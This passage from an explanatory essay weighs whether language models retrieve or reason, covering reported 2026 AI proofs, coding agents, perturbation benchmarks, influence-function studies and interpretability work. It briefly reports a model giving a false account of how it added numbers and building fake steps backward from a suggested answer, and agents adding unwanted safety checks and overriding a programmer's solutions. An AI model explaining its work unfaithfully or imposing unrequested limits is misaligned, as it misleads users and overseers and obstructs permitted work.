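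This result is strong evidence against Wolf's doubt. He had said that models would not challenge a consensus, but this one showed that nearly everyone was wrong. The result also connected two fields, and within days mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. It may still fall short of Wolf's standard for a breakthrough, which was to propose a new area of research.

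The later results were larger. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, in September and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a solver must set *n* yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that they all still need exponentially many steps, and a large body of theory assumed it. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's proof had been checked by computer and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October.

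Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. Golden's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

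On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper, which Anthropic signed with Claude's name, constructs one that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the result.

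| Result | What AI contributed | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728, January | The proof, a formal check and the write-up | Choice of problem and careful prompting |
| Unit distance, May | The counterexample | The question; checking, a shorter proof and a stronger result within weeks |
| Navier–Stokes, September | The proof | The choice of problem, direction of the agents and an earlier line of attack |
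| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | The algorithm | The hypothesis, and simpler proofs afterwards |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | A crucial suggestion late in the argument | The question, and guidance from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine |
| Invariant subspace problem, December | The counterexample | The question, and confirmation of the argument |

These famous problems were unsolved, so no model could have looked up the answers. In two cases, most of what a model could have read suggested the wrong answer. LeCun was therefore wrong to say that language models would not solve new problems. But people posed every one of these questions, so his remark about asking the right question still stands, as does Wolf's about opening new areas.

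The evidence on Wolf's forecast about elegance is mixed. The paper on invariant subspaces is short, but Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand the Riemann proof, although he expected to find it satisfying. Wouter van Doorn, an active contributor to Bloom's site, thinks AI does mathematics better than he does, but says the proofs he writes up from its ideas are simpler and more general than the AI's originals.

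Anthropic also made a smaller misjudgement, or at least invited one. In August 2026, after Claude proved a result about the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the techniques Claude had used to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. That may well be correct about those techniques, but a reader who concluded that Claude was far from a proof would have been wrong, because Claude produced one three months later.

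### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

People disagree about where OpenAI's method for the Navier–Stokes prize problem came from, and someone may have had the method before anyone had the answer. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. On 8 September mathematicians at OpenAI announced that it can. They had directed 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. An *agent* is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a programming environment. The work took 88 hours, or about a century of agent time if all the agents ran throughout.

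The proof adds a smooth outside force to the fluid, which the prize rules allow. Scientific American reported that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach, called forcing, over several years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been extending it with Alpöge in a private collaboration that used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction).

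Buckmaster had put drafts of this work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says OpenAI began its attempt after hearing about his progress. He also says an OpenAI researcher told him the model had not had access to his prompts, but would not say whether it had been trained on users' data (Scientific American). Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI later called it "impossible" that his prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system, "including training". Buckmaster dates the decisive progress to mid-August, within those two months, but he had been working on the problem for longer. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to settle the matter.

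Even if Buckmaster's suspicion were correct, the agents did not look up the proof, because his results covered only fluids without viscosity and, he believed, fluids with a weakened form of it. Full viscosity adds a serious obstacle because it smooths out the sharp concentrations of motion that a blow-up requires. The agents could have found the general strategy, forcing, in published papers, and OpenAI would have known where to direct them if it had received a tip that forcing was working. The dispute therefore affects how much credit the agents deserve for choosing their strategy, but not LeCun's claim, which was about whether a system could carry one through to the end.

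Mathematicians also cared more about fluids with no outside force acting on them. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a heavily AI-assisted proof that these fluids can blow up too. Terence Tao discussed the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

### Karpathy on coding agents

LeCun had also said in March 2025 that nobody knew how to build agents, except by having them regurgitate plans from their training. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's computer vision work, reached a similar judgement from experience. In October 2025 he released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for training a small chatbot from scratch. He wrote on X that he had tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents on it a few times and found them "net unhelpful", possibly because the code was too unlike what they had trained on.

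Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month that the agents he had used kept replacing his own solutions with standard ones they had seen elsewhere, added safety checks he did not want, and used outdated commands. He also expected that it would "take a decade to work through the issues with agents", as a Hacker News headline put it. By a working agent he meant one you could employ like a junior colleague, and he said agents still lacked, among other things, the ability to operate a computer reliably and to keep learning on the job.

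Karpathy's assessment of what agents could do at the time was out of date within about ten weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in November and December, and on 26 December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". In January 2026 he reported that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself in November to having agents write about 80% of it in December. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming. The agents still made mistakes, such as acting on wrong assumptions without checking them and writing far more code than a task needed.

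In the December post, Karpathy also suggested that programmers who got little out of the tools had yet to learn how to use them. Poor use of the tools may therefore explain part of the October failure, though he attributed the change mainly to better models.

The fairest retest is on nanochat itself. In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent experiment with the code for about two days. It found roughly 20 changes that improved training and together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. These were mostly adjustments to a program he had already designed, which is easier than designing it, but the agent was now helpful on that code.

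Broader measurements also show rapid improvement. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reached up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks. However, failing half of all three-day assignments would be unacceptable in an employee, and METR's figure applies to tasks with checkable answers.

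Some programmers have used agents on a much larger scale. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how he supervised Claude while it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days, or nearly 50,000 lines a day. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code and spending about $120,000 on AI.

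A rewrite suits an agent unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one must do and the agent can compare the two. Success at a rewrite is therefore weaker evidence that agents can write code whose design nobody has settled. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for work on the company's own systems, which no outside model has trained on. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

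Karpathy's ten-year estimate runs until 2035. Agents have improved much faster than that seems to imply, but models still do not learn on the job, an item on his list that has hardly changed. If that proves to be the hard part, ten years could still be about right.

### A joke in a photograph

Karpathy had misjudged the pace of progress before. In October 2012, as a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford, he wrote a blog post called *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away*. In it, he discussed a photograph of a man weighing himself in a corridor while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale and onlookers laugh. To get the joke, Karpathy wrote, a computer would have to know that some of the figures are reflections, that a foot adds to the reading, that the man doesn't know it is there, and that presidents don't usually behave this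 way. He suspected that the computer might need a body and years of experience.

Karpathy was right about the systems of 2012. That same month, a neural network from the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the progress that led to current models. In March 2023 Karpathy, by then back at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-4 had solved his example. He sensibly added that the model might have been trained on his post or something based on it, and so could have explained the joke by reproducing that text. Models now explain photographs that nobody has written about, so the ability is real, but Karpathy's picture is poor evidence for it. His guess that a model would need a body to do this was wrong, because GPT-4 had none.

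What he called "really, really far" away arrived roughly ten and a half years later. He gave no date, so nobody can say he was wrong about the timing.

### The replies of autumn 2026

After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", an odd sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *La superintelligence est en train d’arriver*). In September he had made a similar point about the lack of household robots. Driverless taxis exist, but their makers built them specifically to drive, using enormous amounts of data. LeCun's stronger point, which he was already making in March 2025, is that a person learns to drive in a few dozen hours of practice.

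This is a reasonable answer to Wang, since a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be unable to load a dishwasher, but it does not support what LeCun said about invention. Dina reported in July that LeCun accepts that language models handle sequences of symbols well, and mathematics consists largely of symbols. But when LeCun was asked in March 2025 why AI had made no scientific discoveries, he spoke of "new problems" in general and made no exception for mathematics.

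Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind holds a view closer to Wolf's. According to IT之家, he argues that language models cannot replace human genius because they lack its creative leaps, and that they need to simulate the physical world before they write down equations. It is hard to test whether a proof contains a "leap", but the unit distance counterexample looks a good deal like one.

Thore Graepel, a leading member of the AlphaGo team, tried to directly defend the claim about reasoning in an essay published in MIT Technology Review in the autumn. The title was a warning not to be fooled, because language models don't reason. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises the essay in detail. Graepel points out that AlphaGo found its famous 37th move by search. He argues that a language model that writes out its reasoning is still only predicting tokens for longer.

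He gives three reasons why this falls short. A language model keeps no explicit record of which hypotheses it is considering and how confident it is in each. Its knowledge and reasoning methods are tangled together in the same parameters. And it often makes up an explanation after reaching the answer some other way. Good evidence supports the last point. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, which is not how it had done the sum.

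David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected that all three points apply to him too. Graepel replied that people also reason badly unaided, better with pen and paper, and best when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud then asked whether giving a language model similar tools would produce real reasoning by Graepel's own definition. Graepel's plan seems close to that. He has left Google DeepMind to start a company, and the system he describes would use language models to propose steps and a separate judge to decide whether the evidence supports them.

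Mathematics already has such a judge, since Lean checks every step of a formal proof, however the model found it. This may be one reason the great results of 2026 were in mathematics. Graepel asked another critic whether language models were reliable where nobody can check the answer, whether they had produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether the critic would let one decide his medical treatment. The critic conceded that the models had not yet reached that level. These are good questions about trust, but a system that can't be trusted in medicine can still solve new problems.

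LeCun praised the essay and repeated his March 2025 claim that real reasoning requires search and that language models lack it. On this point, at least, he is defending his original position. But he had given the lack of search as the reason language models could not invent, and they have since invented. Either they search in a way he does not count (in the text they write or across thousands of agents), or invention does not need the kind of search he means.

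| Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: language models retrieve and do not solve new problems | Present ability | Largely held for those systems but not for successors |
| LeCun: language models will not provide the ability to invent | Future limits | Overturned for problems that people pose; open for asking the right questions |
| LeCun: scaling up language models will not give human-level AI by March 2027 | Future limits | Open |
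| Wolf: models have not connected unrelated facts to make new knowledge | Present ability | Held for those systems but not for successors |
| Wolf: current trends will not produce scientific revolutions | Future limits | Open |
| Frosst: the systems predict the next most likely word | Mechanism | Held for how they produce text, but it leaves out reinforcement learning |
| Frosst: current technology is not sufficient for AGI | Future limits | Open |
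| Karpathy, 2012: computers cannot understand the joke in the photograph | Present ability | Held for those systems but not for successors |
| Karpathy, 2025: coding agents are unhelpful on nanochat | Present ability | Held for those systems, as he used them, but not for successors |
| Karpathy, 2025: agents will need about a decade | Future limits | Open |
| Anthropic: Claude's techniques of August 2026 will not lead to a Riemann proof | Future limits | Open |
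| Graepel: language models keep no explicit record of their hypotheses | Mechanism | Held for the model alone |
| Graepel: language models do not reason | Present ability | Untestable until critics agree on what counts as reasoning |

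## How can one test whether a system is only looking things up?

LeCun and Chollet both argued that language models mostly retrieve what they have stored. A correct answer does not refute them, because the model could have either remembered it or worked it out. Researchers mainly tell the difference by changing the details of a problem, tracing an answer back to the training text, examining the network while it works, or setting a problem that nobody has solved.

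### Changing the names and numbers

One test is to change the numbers in a problem, which should make a model fail if it has memorised the problem and its answer but make little difference if it works the answer out. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tried this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Apple builds language models, but the study used other organisations' models. The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers.

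They also added remarks that don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of four of the 25 models got right.

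| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The researchers suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to "replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". The drop with new names and numbers is weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and chance could account for some of the other drops, because there were only 100 original questions. A model that can answer 80% of such questions will typically score about four points above or below that on a set of 100. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than the middle of their range on the variants. That looks like too many to be luck, but all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those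 happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants.

The original questions seem to have been slightly easier than the variants. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the variants contained larger numbers. They retested 20 of the models, comparing each question with its own variants, and the drop was statistically significant for only eight. For four of these, it was no longer significant once they allowed for the size of the numbers. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they could find no better explanation than learnt patterns. A test with so few questions can miss real drops, so the other 12 models may have been affected too. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under their critics' statistical assumptions, though they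 prefer their own assumptions.

The irrelevant remarks caused much larger drops, which chance cannot explain. But a model might reasonably treat any detail in a question as something the questioner wants taken into account. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its own remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new ones and GPT-5.5 judged which were irrelevant. Using all 945 produced a drop close to the one Apple had found. The drop was at most two percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, with only the 117 remarks that GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant.

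The audit may have made the test too easy, since other models will probably also ignore remarks that GPT-5.5 easily ignores. Ambiguity also doesn't account for every failure in Apple's paper. One question gives the current prices of some school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview calculated his total using last year's prices.

Some newer models cope well with altered problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by much more for models with published weights, some of which scored zero on certain changes. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem. *Measuring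 Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used Apple's 100 source questions and found that only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when distracting context was added.

The size of the drop also depends on how much the question is changed. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), Apple's variants lowered accuracy by an average of 2.36%, and variants that also changed the meaning of the question lowered it by 8.28%. Altered questions can leak into training data too. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) notes that Apple's were public before Claude Haiku 4.5's training cutoff, so that model may have been trained on them.

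A perfect score on altered questions shows only that a model isn't looking up finished answers. It could still recognise the type of problem, look up a stored method for solving it and fill in the new numbers, which is roughly what Chollet thought language models did.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another Apple study, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight disks. Near that point they also began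 to write less, although most of their 64,000-token limit was unused.

The best evidence that a model was looking up answers came from comparing two puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time, but failed a shorter river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Three actors and their three agents have to cross in a boat that holds two, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The researchers suggested that larger river crossings rarely appeared in the models' training data because the web contains few examples of them.

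*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet Apple counted every such failure against the models. The objection is correct, but it does not explain why the models failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved.

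Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on that version. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested it only on solvable crossings. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, or with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair crossing is long but easy, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

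Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write the tower solutions. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, so the output limit prevents full solutions only for towers of 13 or more disks. The models failed at eight or nine disks, which take between 2,500 and 5,200 tokens. They may have cut their answers short before reaching the limit, since one answer included a plan to stop early "to avoid making this too long". But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks, and no answer reached the limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed at around eight disks when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time.

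In a small trial, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always succeeded. This shows that they could produce the method, but it is poor evidence against lookup, because that program has been in programming textbooks for decades.

When Apple's researchers put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point. The method should have helped if they had failed mainly because they had no stored solution. They seem instead to have made mistakes while carrying out its steps.

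Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of this kind. They suppose that the network pays slightly the wrong amount of attention to each earlier token, that these small errors build up with the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: the noise *r* and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

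1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is above 99.9% at length 30, 63% at length 100 and 11% at length 300. Steady noise can therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse. In tests using about 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted most of the eight tasks but failed completely on one. The researchers report that the simpler formula (1 − *p*)^*n*, which treats errors as independent, did not fit well.

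If noise is the problem, checking each step should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a 20-disk tower into its 1,048,575 moves and asked for each move separately. They repeated each request until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, *k*. If a model gives the right move with probability *p* and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the vote picks the right move with probability

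1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the whole tower without a mistake, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The real system finished without a mistake, using fairly small models without reasoning training. The researchers divided the work in advance, so the result shows that models can reliably carry out a long procedure, not that they can devise one.

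Single models have improved less. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 could solve the tower puzzle at the fourth difficulty level. Apple's observation about the puzzle was therefore accurate for the models it tested, but its suggestion that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning is still open.

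### Tracing answers to the training text

If a model looked up an answer, documents containing that answer should have affected it strongly. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ruis did the work at Cohere and so could search the training text, which few outsiders can do for a commercial model.

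The obvious way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. That would cost far too much for millions of documents, so the researchers used an estimate called an *influence function*. Let *a* be the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make the answer more probable, and *d* the direction that makes the document more probable. The document's influence on the answer is then roughly

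*a* · *H*⁻¹*d*,

where *H* describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction. In other words, a document supports an answer if learning the document also makes the answer more likely. As a check, the researchers removed the most influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

The researchers asked each model 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple math questions, such as the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of the line between two points. They then ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each reply and looked for the answer in the top 500.

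| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Answers to intermediate steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions did appear elsewhere in the sample, but the documents containing them had little influence. The influential documents often explained a method. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included some that gave the formula for a slope in code or mathematical notation. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

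This is good evidence that the same model retrieves some answers and works out others. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, and the documents that mattered most for the mathematical questions might have been too rare to appear in it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums, because the influential documents they found were plainly relevant. They also ignored the later training that taught the models to follow instructions, and they chose only kinds of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, so harder problems might give a different result.

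Later studies chose the training data and observed what a model learned from it. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained networks on sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that particular kinds of sequence improved particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that starting with such data helped larger models learn afterwards from ordinary language, code and mathematics. The sequences contained no facts about the world, so the models must have gained something more general than stored answers. Neither study traced the source of individual answers.

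### Looking inside the network

A model that only stores sequences does not need to track the situation they describe. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested this with Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any discs they trap. The researchers trained a small network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, each written as a square such as "A4". They did not give it the board or the rules. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise every one.

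The researchers then trained a second, simpler network, called a *probe*, to predict what was on each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained Othello network. They also altered the activity to represent a board with one disc flipped, and the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. So the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed, because the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, not whether it was black or white.

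The Othello result refutes the general claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only the sequences. It does not show that a chatbot has an equally complete picture of a kitchen or a company, because Othello's rules are few and exact, and the network was trained only on millions of games.

Anthropic used a similar intervention to study how its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The researchers first trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model. The substitute divides the model's activity into *features*, patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". They used it to find which activity at the line break stood for "rabbit". When they weakened or replaced that activity in the original model, the ending of the line changed.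 They had expected to find no planning, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

Planning on a very small scale may be common. In an online discussion of Anthropic's results, one of the researchers gave the example of asking a model what to call someone who studies the stars. To begin its reply with "An" rather than "A", the model must already have chosen "astronomer".

Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on it. *What's the plan?* found evidence of planning in many more models by other methods, so the result seems to depend on where researchers look and what they change. The tracing method also has limits, since Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

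Asking the model how it got an answer is much easier, but it is not a reliable test, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of adding 36 and 59 showed. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, and separately learned to do addition. In another case, the researchers gave it a calculation it could not do, involving the cosine of a large number, and suggested an answer. The model wrote out steps that a reader would have taken for reasoning, but it had copied the answer from the prompt and worked backwards to choose steps that would lead there.

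The same study found that even a memorised fact can be useful in unexpected places. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. The year of publication was 1959 plus the volume number, so the model needed the same last digit. The text contained no sum, so a printed table of sums would have helped only if something had first recognised that addition was needed.

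### Setting problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems are the strongest test, because a model cannot look up an answer that nobody has written down. The other methods all leave some doubt about what the model's training text contained. Specialists have usually spent years searching for a solution to a well-known open problem, and if they could not find one in the literature, a model probably did not either. The proofs of 2026 are therefore better evidence against lookup than any score on a school maths test.

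An answer that has never been written down need not be important. There are about 8 × 10^39 ways to choose two 20-digit numbers to multiply. Even if each of the roughly 1.5 × 10^13 tokens in Llama 3's training text had been the answer to a different multiplication, the chance that the text included the answer to a randomly chosen one would be about 1 in 5 × 10^26. The models that got all their 20-digit multiplications right in October 2026 must therefore have calculated the answers. But they could have learned the method from any arithmetic textbook, whereas the standard methods have usually failed on a famous open problem.

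The main danger is that someone may already have solved the problem. A list may call a problem "open" only because the person who keeps it has not heard of the solution, as happened with the ten Erdős problems. A second danger, illustrated by the Navier–Stokes dispute, is that the model or the people directing it may have learned part of the solution from unpublished work.

New exam questions have a milder form of the same problem. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 exam. This may mean the models had seen some of the 2024 questions during training. Researchers can reduce the risk by using a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the question, keeping a record of everything it reads while it works, and asking specialists to compare its solution with the closest earlier work. Even then, someone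 may find a forgotten paper years later that already contained the solution.

Solving an open problem shows that a model can do more than look things up, but not how often it does. Failing to solve one shows very little, since people have failed too. Developers are more likely to announce the problems their models solved than the ones they didn't, and a model that proves a theorem may still answer most everyday questions from memory. The test also needs a way to check the answer, so it works much better in mathematics than in history or medicine.

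### How much of an answer is lookup?

In these experiments, the same model could both look things up and reason. Cohere's smaller model apparently retrieved many of its facts but worked out slopes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used both memory and calculation in a single sum. It matters how much a model retrieves for a given task, because that determines which changes to the task will make it fail.

| What the model retrieves | What would defeat it | Example |
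|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | Different names or numbers | Many of the factual answers from Cohere's models |
| A small fact, as one step | A question that needs a fact it has not learned | The last digit of 36 + 59 |
| A method | A problem that no known method solves | The slope of a line between two points |
| Ideas from several fields | Possibly a problem that needs an entirely new idea | The unit distance counterexample |

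People who say that a model "only looks things up" usually mean that it retrieves whole answers, but their evidence often shows only that it retrieves methods. A system that retrieves whole answers is useless on new problems, while one that retrieves methods and applies them correctly can do most of an engineer's or accountant's daily work.

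## Why might the people who built a system underrate it?

Builders can test their systems more thoroughly than outsiders can, yet many have been wrong about what those systems could do. They may believe a system is less capable than it is because they infer too much from how they trained it, prompt it badly, or rely on their memory of an older model. Professional modesty and self-interest mostly affect what builders say in public, so a builder who understates a system for those reasons may privately know better.

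### Knowing the training but not the result

Developers train a language model but do not write the strategies it ends up with, and people who overlook this often argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. So predicting the next token is all the model does.
3. Predicting the next token does not involve adding, planning or some other ability.
4. So the model does not have that ability.

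Developers first train a model to predict text, though they now add training that rewards correct or helpful answers. Concluding that prediction is "all the model does" confuses what the training rewards with how the model produces the rewarded output. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet it produced animals that can see and remember. Predicting text also often does involve the ability in question. For example, the best way to predict what follows "48,217 + 36,594 =" is to add the numbers. A given model may not do this, but being trained to predict text doesn't prevent it from learning to.

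*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether language models have minds, a broader question than whether they can do a specific task such as addition. Two of the four researchers work at Google. The paper calls arguments from a model's origins "etiological". It argues that they can weaken the case that a model has a mind but cannot refute that case, because they tend to assume what they are supposed to prove.

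In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) describe a closely related mistake they call the *redescription fallacy*. It is to argue that a system cannot have an ability just because a simpler, less flattering description also fits what the system does. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings, and a brain could not think because it is only cells firing. Such an argument needs separate evidence that nothing fitting the simpler description could have the ability.

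Sometimes a system's design does show what it cannot do. Before current language models, some programs represented a sentence by averaging lists of numbers that stood for its words. The average is the same whatever order the words come in, so no amount of training could teach such a program to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". ELIZA's rules likewise determine what it could do. The description "it predicts the next token" rules out much less, because it fits both a useless model that always guesses "the" and one that writes out a correct proof word by word.

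People who call language models just next-token predictors also stop at an arbitrary level of description. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a hard-nosed critic could say the models don't even predict words and are "just number crunchers". If it is fair to describe the arithmetic as prediction because developers trained the model to predict, it may also be fair to describe some of the prediction as planning, as long as experiments support that.

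Millière and Buckner conclude that people often cannot tell what a model can do from its design, training objective, size and training data, and have to study the trained model. Builders know more than anyone about the design and the training, so they can be too confident when they infer from these what the model cannot do. Weizenbaum noticed in 1966 that people tend to dismiss what a program does once someone has explained how it works.

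Low-level knowledge is still useful for predicting particular failures. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-3's software treated "940" as one token but split "941" into "9" and "41", which helps explain its trouble with arithmetic. Models also used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". The software may pass them the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", so they do not receive the individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception. A builder who knew how the software split text could have predicted both weaknesses, but would have been wrong to conclude that the models could not count.

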